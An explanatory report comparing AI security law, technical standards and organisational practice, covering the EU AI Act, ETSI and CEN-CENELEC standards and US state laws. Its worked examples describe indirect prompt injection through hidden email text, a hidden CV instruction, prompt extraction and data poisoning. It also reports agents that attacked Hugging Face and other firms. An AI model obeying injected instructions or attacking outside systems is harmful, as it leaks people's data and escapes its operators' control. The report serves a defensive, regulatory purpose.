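# Formal standards and organisational practice in AI security: which protects AI systems, and on what evidence

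## What AI security covers and how it is governed

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its model from people who try to steal, alter, misuse or disable them. ETSI, one of the three bodies that write European standards, classes it as a branch of cybersecurity in its 2025 standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. Legislators promote AI security by imposing legal duties, standards bodies by publishing agreed documents, and companies through their own staff, budgets and habits. People in the field disagree about how much each contributes.

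In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe how the meaning of "AI security" has broadened. Early work dealt mainly with inputs that fool a classifier and with tampered training data, when a model was a small part of a larger system and did one bounded job, such as spotting fraud. Companies now connect language models to email, customer records and code, and an attacker who gains control of such a model may reach all of these. Gekker and colleagues also count the use of AI to defend ordinary networks, and tests of whether a model helps hackers, as AI security. The definition above leaves these two subjects out because they do not concern attacks on an AI system.

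AI security also leaves out accidents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes of bad output from non-adversarial ones, such as a shift in the data since training. For example, a sales forecast can go wrong because shoppers have changed their habits, without anyone having attacked the system.

### What an attacker can reach

An attacker can go after the training data, the model itself, the prompts and tools through which it works, or the software underneath. The heart of the model is its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and what the attacker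 wants, can touch and knows. These are the main ones:

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants |
| Model poisoning | Alters the weights or the training process, or offers a doctored model for others to build on |
| Weight theft | Copies the file that holds the weights |
| Model extraction | Works out details of the model's design or weights from its answers to chosen queries |
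| Membership inference | Finds out whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | Infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs |
| Evasion | Makes a small change to an input, such as a picture of a stop sign, so that the model gets it wrong |
| Direct prompt injection | Types in instructions that change what the system does, against the operator's wishes |
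| Indirect prompt injection | Hides such instructions in a document, web page or email that the system later reads |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so as to get round the limits on the model's output |

Some of these attacks take little effort. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered more than 60% of application designers' hidden prompts from some models by using a small set of fixed queries, including a request to repeat the whole conversation. Poisoning can be practical too, because the attacker may need to control only a relatively small part of the training data. It is also hard to detect. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so it requires them to record where their public training data came from and how they got it.

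Prompt injection works because applications built on language models join the operator's instructions and an outsider's text into one input, and the model cannot reliably tell which part carries authority. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged that current models were still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. They suggested that designers assume the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, and limit what that output can do.

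Conventional cybersecurity protects the ordinary software, networks, accounts and machines on which an AI system runs. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the other two European standards bodies, notes that AI systems depend on this protection but covers only the AI-specific part and leaves the rest to other standards. A company could therefore follow an AI security standard fully and still have its model's weights copied by a thief who has an administrator's password and knows nothing about machine learning. Conventional defences can also miss attacks specific to AI. A firewall, for example, will let a prompt injection through because it processes the injection as ordinary text. The EU has a separate law on the security of digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the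 Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard under that law to 18 November 2026.

### From law to practice

A regulatory rule is a legal duty that an authority or a court can enforce. The EU's AI Act contains one for AI security. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate or how an engineer would achieve it.

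A technical standard is an agreed document stating which security measures or results a system should have. In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Many useful documents, including the NIST taxonomy, have no binding effect.

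Management-system standards set out how an organisation assigns, runs and reviews its security work, including who owns a risk, how managers decide what to do about it, and how they check whether the decision worked. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known example for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. Management-system standards require a process for setting and regularly reviewing limits on what an AI system can access, whereas a technical standard might require the limits themselves.

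Organisational practice is what people in an organisation do about security, including their priorities, staffing, habits and responses to warnings. Rules and standards can cover it, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code commits providers to defining who is responsible for which risks, giving those people money, staff, information and computing power, and promoting a "healthy risk culture". An outsider can verify a list of names fairly easily, but would find it much harder to inspect a culture.

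These instruments form a chain in which a law sets a duty in general words, a standard spells it out, an organisation carries it out, and an auditor or authority checks. The EU has built this chain more formally than most because, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, legislators modelled the AI Act on product-safety law. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks one or more of the three standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a manufacturer that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities take its product to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

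A standard with this status is what this section means by a harmonised standard. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, warns that many people misunderstand the term, which is often used for any standard written at the Commission's request. A standard creates the presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. Under the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so it does not apply to requirements the standard leaves out. Providers may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the law themselves, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* notes, but they then have to show by their own argument that they comply.

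For AI security, the middle of this chain is still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its update of 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. By October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It had not cited ETSI's cybersecurity standard by then, so following that standard brings no presumption of conformity with the Act, even though it is a finished European Standard. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard was a draft out for comment in May 2026. Companies that train general-purpose models can follow the code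 of practice, but that gives no presumption of conformity either.

### Who does the checking

Claims that an organisation meets a requirement take several forms, which buyers often confuse. In a self-declaration, the organisation makes the claim on its own evidence. Most providers of high-risk AI systems will be able to self-declare under the AI Act, keeping technical documentation that an authority can demand later.

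In an attestation, an independent auditor gives an opinion on controls that the organisation has described. A control is a single protective measure, technical or organisational, such as limiting who can open a file. The usual example of an attestation is a SOC 2 report, common among American software companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The organisation has considerable influence over which controls the auditor examines.

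Certification is a statement by an independent body that an organisation or product meets a named standard. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate applies to the organisation's management system within a stated scope, which may include the head office and the data centre but exclude the AI product the customer is buying. The certificate also does not establish that any particular system withstands attack.

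Public authorities differ from all of these because the organisation does not hire them. They can demand documents and impose penalties, but they tend to get involved late.

### One email, four instruments

A retailer might use a customer-service assistant, built on a language model, to read incoming email, look up orders and send replies. Someone could email a complaint about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, instructions to look up other customers' records and send them to an outside address. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. If the assistant has permission to open any record and email any address, it may send the records out in what looks like a routine reply.

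The AI Act's cybersecurity duty would probably not apply, since an ordinary retail assistant is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Data-protection law would require the retailer to secure personal data in proportion to the risk and to report a breach that endangers the people concerned, though it contains nothing specific about hidden text in emails. The authority would normally hear of the failure from the retailer or an angry customer, only after the records were gone.

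ETSI's standard addresses the problem more directly. It requires the retailer and the assistant's developer to grant the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job, and to assess the risk of each. This is the most valuable provision for the case, because an assistant that could open only the record of the customer who wrote in, and reply only to that customer, could leak little even if the injection succeeded. The standard also requires checks on inputs, a tested plan for incidents, logs of what the system and its users do, and a security test before deployment, which might have found the weakness. However, it only recommends analysing the logs, so the retailer could meet the logging requirement and hold a complete record of the theft, yet fail to detect it because nobody looked.

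A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 would require the retailer to identify the risks the assistant brings, assign them an owner, choose controls, and check its own arrangements through internal audits and management reviews. An auditor could notice that nobody had assessed the assistant, but only if it fell within the certificate's scope and the auditor sampled it. The auditor would not normally test the assistant with a hostile email.

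The rest depends on organisational practice, such as whether an engineer who asks for narrower permissions gets them, along with the two more weeks she needs before launch. Someone has to read the logs. An employee who sees a strange outgoing reply has to know whom to tell, and a manager has to be willing to switch the assistant off, even in the busiest week of the year. These people are the most likely to notice an attack while there is still time to limit it. If they miss it, customers may be the first to notice, when their details turn up elsewhere.

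### Three meanings of "effective"

People who argue about whether a rule or standard is effective can mean quite different things by "effective". One is coverage, which is whether the text addresses the threat. ETSI's standard covers the email case reasonably well, because its introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk and its provision on permissions would limit the damage. Anyone can settle a question of coverage by reading the document.

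Adherence is whether organisations do what the text requires, and to judge it somebody has to look at the retailer's real permission settings. It also depends on how precise the text is. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" for confidential model weights, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company has them. Gekker and colleagues want standards to specify controls such as encryption and network segmentation with properties that an auditor can measure. (Several of them work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies, and they disclose that they could gain from such standards. The point is sound all the same.)

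Outcome means whether breaches become fewer or smaller. Customers and governments ultimately care about this, but it is the hardest to establish. Researchers have to compare organisations that adopted a measure with similar ones that did not, and count breaches that many victims never detect or report.

Good results on one of these do not guarantee good results on the next. A company may fully follow a standard that omits an important threat, or fail to read one that is thorough. Some attacks succeed even when a company fully follows a thorough standard. CEN-CENELEC's drafters state that the effect of their measures depends on implementation and circumstances, and that they do not guarantee protection against every attack. A retailer with no known breach may have sound controls, but it may also not have been attacked yet, or the evidence of a breach may be in a log that nobody has opened.

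## The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that companies spend too little on security because other people bear most of the losses when it fails. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, explained the economics in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, has used the same economics to argue that governments have to intervene. Both were writing about conventional cybersecurity, but their reasoning applies to an AI system to the extent that its failures hurt people other than its maker.

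### Why a firm spends too little

Take a company that sells AI software for screening job applications. Its customers are 200 employers, and it holds the records of applicants who never chose to deal with it. A breach would cost the company €10 million, the employers €20 million between them, and the applicants another €20 million. These invented figures show what it faces in a year:

| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Company's expected loss | Spending plus company's loss | Other people's expected loss | Cost to everyone |
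|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 40% | €4m | €4m | €16m | €20m |
| €1m | 20% | €2m | €3m | €8m | €11m |
| €3m | 10% | €1m | €4m | €4m | €8m |
| €6m | 5% | €0.5m | €6.5m | €2m | €8.5m |

The company does best by spending €1 million. The best result for everyone combined comes from spending €3 million, but the extra €2 million would save the company only €1 million, while saving employers and applicants €4 million. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The table also shows that a rule can set the requirement too high, since at €6 million the added spending is greater than the harm it prevents.

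Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof generally fell on the customer. According to Anderson, American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well. The comparison covers only a few countries and applies only partly to AI. A disputed withdrawal involves one customer and one known bank, whereas a job applicant whose details turn up for sale may never learn which of a dozen companies leaked them. Making companies pay damages would therefore not be enough, and supporters of binding rules also want duties that apply before a breach.

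Schneier made a similar argument in 2016, after attackers had used hijacked webcams and video recorders to knock websites offline. He wrote that "neither the buyer nor the seller cares", because the owners' cheap devices still worked, the makers had already been paid, and the victims had no dealings with either. A recent AI case has the same structure, although the AI system was the attacker and not the target. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

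The argument is weaker for the theft of model weights. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, already has strong reasons to guard weights that were very expensive to produce and that a rival could use. But the developer would not bear the whole loss if a thief used the model to attack hospitals.

Competition would solve part of the problem if buyers could see how secure a product was. In the example, raising spending from €1 million to €3 million cuts the employers' expected loss by €2 million, or €10,000 each. If they could verify the improvement, they would pay up to that much more for it, and the company would be better off overall. They cannot, because a careless seller can make the same claims on its website. Suppose they guess that half of all sellers are careful, and each offers any seller an extra €5,000. The careless seller collects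 this too and remains €1 million a year better off than the careful one. Careful sellers then cut back or leave, buyers learn to expect less, and the premium disappears. Anderson took this argument from the economist George Akerlof, who used it in 1970 to explain why bad used cars drive out good ones.

A company might promise to spend the €3 million anyway. But it might have one rival that has made the same promise, and a firm that skips the work might also launch earlier and take €2 million of business from the other. If only one firm breaks its promise, it gains €3 million and the other loses €2 million. If both do, each gains €1 million. Each firm therefore does better by breaking its promise, whatever the other does, and employers and applicants bear an extra €8 million in expected harm. A conscientious manager might accept the €1 million cost of being careful, but not the additional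 loss of €2 million of business to a rival. A rule that binds both firms prevents that additional loss, which is one reason why some companies ask for regulation.

Anderson thought it rational for software companies to ship early and fix security later, because the first product to win customers often keeps them. Frontier developers face similar pressure. OpenAI allowed for it in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, but no outsider could have directly enforced either promise.

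### What the law demands

Four sets of rules bear most directly on AI security. As of December 2026, two of them apply.

| Rule | Who must comply | Largest fine or civil penalty | Enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | National authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
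| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
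| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

#### High-risk systems

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as poisoning, inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, and breaches of confidentiality.

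Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the screening company would have to comply and plan for an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to rank it first. The article covers inputs designed to make the model err, which include the hidden line, though it does not name prompt injection. It fits other cases less well, since an employee who tampers with the rankings is hard to describe as a third party. A thief who copies the weights alters nothing, so the provider's duty would have to rest on the words about confidentiality.

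Article 15(5) was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but legislators postponed it through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The new date is December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. In the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators attribute the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking conformity.

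The Omnibus left Article 15(5) unchanged, but several provisions affect its reach. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The screening company could launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without having to comply, and it might put off a redesign, even one that improved security, to avoid coming under the rules. Legislators also moved machinery into a group of products to which Article 15 does not directly apply. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

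National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. But the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

Breaches of Article 15 carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the *Article 15* page of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. The careless company in the example saves €1 million a year, so if it expected a €15 million fine, complying would save it money only if its chance of being caught in any year were above one in 15. For small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two limits applies, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms called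 small mid-caps. If the screening company were one of these, with a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would be €3 million, and its chance of being caught would have to be above one in three. An order to fix the system, or the loss of customers after a public finding, would add to the deterrent, but the fine alone could easily be too small to deter firms of this size.

#### General-purpose models

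Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to threaten public safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, test the model against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

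The Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 turns this into specific measures. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders and its own staff. It then puts in place the controls listed in an appendix, or others that achieve the same objectives. For unreleased weights, these include:

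- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption in storage and transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- named authorisation for each person and program with access, reviewed at least every six months
- background checks on staff who could reach the weights
- sandboxes (sealed-off environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

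Signatories also commit to testing their own defences with simulated attacks and to having a security team follow up alerts. They describe these measures in a report that the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. In the same report, they must justify any substitute for a listed control. They must also submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

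Providers can choose whether to sign the code, but Article 55 binds them either way. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. It cannot rely on a harmonised standard, because the Commission had not even requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, as European Parliament Research notes.

Few other regulators have powers over software comparable to the European Commission's. Its *Article 101* allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, and for refusing documents or access to a model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access can extend to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model. The Commission may also order a provider to switch off logging so that the provider cannot watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before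 it opens formal proceedings.

#### California and New York

The two American laws work mainly through disclosure. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 does not specify how strong that protection must be, but a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

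SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and no one had yet been hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft under this requirement. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to inform the state about dangerous models.

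New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on terms that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Companies can largely reuse the same paperwork. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample framework that combines text derived from the EU code and SB 53.

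### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal questions to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining those powers. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes these as an investigation into incidents in which the two companies' agents hacked other firms. The Office has so far imposed no fines.

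The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies at all, which lawyers dispute, according to Constantin. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the California complaint describes the models behind the Hugging Face attack as experimental. The code, by contrast, covers a model's whole life and has a section on unreleased weights. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, it would do little to regulate a developer's most capable models during the months when only the developer's own staff can use them.

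California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes the Attorney General's charge that the company "endangered the public". The complaint's heading cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53. Opponents of new legislation could reasonably take this as a sign that general law already applies to AI companies. However, the case came late, four months after the attack.

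### Do the texts leave too much open?

Critics object that the Act specifies results and leaves the choice of measures to the company. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and Article 55 an "adequate" one, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. The paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness does not mention cybersecurity. The screening company could spend its €1 million and call the result appropriate, and the authority would have to prove otherwise.

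Supporters reply that legislators left the wording open on purpose, so that more detailed documents could fill it in. For frontier developers this is largely true. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest articulation to date of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. A developer may depart from a listed control, but it must explain why to an authority that can demand to see the servers. For high-risk systems the detail is not yet settled, because the standard meant to provide it, prEN 18282, is still a draft.

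SB 53 instead holds a company to its own published framework. This gives the state something definite to enforce, but it also encourages developers to be vague, because a promise of "industry-leading protections" is much harder to break than a promise of hardware encryption and six-monthly access reviews. The Attorney General can punish a developer for failing to publish a framework, but would find it much harder to punish one for publishing a vague framework.

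### Is legislation too slow?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and prompt injection got its name in 2022. The duty of providers of high-risk systems to defend against it will begin in December 2027 at the earliest, six years after the proposal, and attackers can exploit it in the meantime. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, dismisses the Omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* as a largely cosmetic change that gave Brussels more time.

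Open wording partly answers the objection that rules go out of date, so it is difficult to press that objection while also objecting that the rules are vague. Article 15(5) can cover a hidden instruction in a CV because its drafters described a kind of attack in general terms. If they had listed the controls that experts recommended in 2021, the text would satisfy critics who want specific rules, but it would already be out of date. The detail is better placed in documents that are easier to revise. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and, in rare cases, to allow emergency updates that take effect at once.

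The Hugging Face attack suggests that enforcement can lag further behind than the text of the rules. The code had called for sandboxes around models since July 2025, a year before the agents got out. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, days after the attack (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The team in the title is the AI Office's evaluation unit. A year earlier, the code's chairs had called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit, and for much higher pay so that the Office could compete with the companies for staff.

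## The case for technical and management standards

An authority with a few dozen specialists cannot examine every AI system from scratch to decide whether its security is "appropriate". Supporters of standards want experts to answer most of that question in advance, in documents that companies can follow and auditors can check them against.

Specific requirements are easier to check than general ones. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. ETSI's rule on recording the sources of public training data is more specific, and an auditor could check a sample of those records in an afternoon.

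Standards also give small companies expertise they could not afford to hire. A firm with 30 employees that sells software for screening job applications probably employs nobody who has studied how to poison a model. ETSI's standard draws on publications by NIST, the British and German cybersecurity agencies, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, and anyone can download its 16 pages for free.

A shared standard also gives outsiders a common basis for judgment. An employer choosing between two screening products can write the same requirement into both contracts. An insurer can ask about the standard before setting a premium, and a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can look at what specialists had agreed was reasonable.

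The screening company from the earlier example shows what such a yardstick could be worth. Spending €3 million on security instead of €1 million would leave it €1 million a year worse off, because its customers would not pay for an improvement they could not see. If an auditor could verify the improvement for €100,000 a year, the company could charge its customers up to the €2 million they would gain and end up as much as €900,000 ahead, without the threat of a fine. This works only if a careless rival would fail the audit, because customers could not tell the two companies apart if both could get the same certificate.

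Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, is a prominent supporter of standards. In Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, he calls the ETSI standard a "common, rigorous foundation for securing AI systems". He adds that it lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems, but no standard can deliver that. Gekker and colleagues support standards on stricter terms, calling for measurable controls.

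### ETSI's baseline

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, grew out of the United Kingdom's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which dates from January 2025. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* notes that it follows the code closely. (HackerOne sells security testing, which the standard encourages.) One definition still mentions "the voluntary Code", apparently an oversight. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025. This was 11 months after the British code, far less time than legislators needed for the AI Act. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as their own standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

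The standard has 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles, which cover five phases of an AI system's life. Forty-nine of the provisions include a requirement, marked by "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
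| Secure deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Forty of the standard's 49 provisions with requirements fall under design and development. Some of these matter most after launch, such as the requirement to have a tested incident plan, but the standard is still noticeably less strict about systems already in use. Of its four provisions on monitoring, only the one on keeping logs is mandatory. It also recommends, but does not require, independent security testers.

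The provisions assign duties to three main groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators build it into their own organisation or keep it running, and Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One organisation can belong to several groups. The firm that built the retailer's email assistant is a Developer. The retailer is a System Operator, and also a Data Custodian because it controls the customer records.

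| Who must act | Examples of what the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system's security before release; provide security updates where possible; limit attacks through any interface offered to customers; publish cryptographic hashes (short codes that reveal whether anyone has altered a file) for model components it shares |
| System Operator | Test the system before deployment; keep logs; adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI; justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model |
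| Data Custodian | Ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data |
| Developer and System Operator | Grant the system only the permissions it needs; publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities; re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use |

End-users mostly receive protection and information, though one provision also requires them to protect sensitive data.

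One of the most useful requirements is that a Developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve must tell the System Operator, who must tell the End-users. Developers cannot reliably prevent prompt injection, so the assistant's maker would have to tell the retailer about it. The retailer could no longer assume that somebody else had dealt with it, and would have a good reason to narrow the assistant's permissions.

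An auditor could check some provisions within minutes, for example by looking for a policy for reporting vulnerabilities on the company's website. But the standard also requires organisations to design systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks" without specifying how strong an attack they must withstand or how often they may fail. ETSI's separate guidance on assessing conformity (TS 104 216) and its guide with examples (TR 104 128) should help auditors reach similar judgements.

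The provision on choosing controls raises a harder problem. System Operators must apply controls to the risks they find, but may take account of cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company's risk tolerance normally reflects what the company itself stands to lose, so in the screening example it would spend only €1 million. The standard would make the company analyse the threat and record its decision, which is better than ignoring the threat, but might not make it spend the other €2 million.

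### Following data poisoning through the European draft

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026) is more specialised. It is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, and its main clause is organised by type of attack. For data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model, it has separate provisions on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, the same five verbs the article uses.

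The draft defines data poisoning as tampering with either training data or data that a system looks up while in use. Planting a false document in the files that a chatbot searches therefore counts as data poisoning, even though the model itself has not changed.

Suppose the screening company retrains its model every three months on past applications and the employers' records of whom they hired. A fraudster steals one employer's password, adds 400 fake applicants who all list the same invented training course, and marks them all as hired. After the next retraining, the model ranks anyone who mentions the course highly, and the fraudster sells this tip to jobseekers.

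Under the draft, the company would begin with its *circumstances*, including what the system is for, how employers use it and which assets need protection. It would record that 200 employers can add to the training data. A binding annex on AI-specific assets supports this step.

It would then look for *vulnerabilities*. Anyone who controls an employer's account can change what the model learns, and nobody reviews new records before retraining. Next, it would identify the *threats* that could exploit these weaknesses, such as a fraudster who wants to sell a way past the filter. The *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The company might judge that an attack is fairly unlikely in any one quarter, but that it could distort thousands of hiring decisions before anyone noticed.

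The company would then choose its measures. It might do the following:

| Type of measure | Purpose | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep bad data out | Use a new hiring record only after someone at the employer has confirmed it separately |
| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Flag groups of applicants who share an unusual phrase and were all hired |
| Respond | Act on the warning | Stop retraining and go back to the previous model |
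| Resolve | Remove the cause | Delete the fake records and retrain on the rest |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | Cap how far one employer's records can change the rankings |

The draft uses "control" more narrowly than is usual in security, to mean a measure that contains damage or stops it from spreading or recurring. This may be the most valuable row in the table because poisoned data is hard to detect, and the cap would reduce the effect of the fake records even if the company never discovered them.

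The draft's next provisions cover *testing*, including one on resistance to poisoning and another on acceptance criteria. The company could add harmless fake records to a copy of its training data, retrain the model, and check whether the rankings moved and the alarm went off. It could decide beforehand that 400 records from one employer must not move any applicant by more than, say, five places in a ranking of 1,000. It would need to repeat such tests during the system's life, because the fraudster gets another chance each time the model is retrained.

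Finally, the company would *document* the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and write instructions for the employers. An authority could then trace a weakness to the measure that addresses it and to the test result. This is much more informative than a statement that the company takes security seriously. But the company must have asked the right questions at the start. If it never considered that an attacker might take over a customer's account, it could complete every later step carefully and still be open to this attack.

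### What the draft leaves out

The fraudster got in with a stolen password. Protecting passwords is conventional cybersecurity, which is outside the draft's scope, so the company could conform to prEN 18282 without adding a second login step for employers. In a draft request of May 2022, quoted in CEN-CENELEC's proposal for the standard, the European Commission originally wanted measures against attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure" (the ordinary computers and networks) as well as on AI-specific assets. Leaving conventional cybersecurity to other standards avoids duplication, but a buyer could not tell from a certificate of conformity with prEN 18282 alone whether the company had secured its logins.

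The text mentions organisational solutions in its scope, but its recommended organisational controls are in a non-binding annex. They include running an AI management system, following good software engineering practice and covering AI in the company's information security management. A provider could therefore claim conformity without adopting any of the three.

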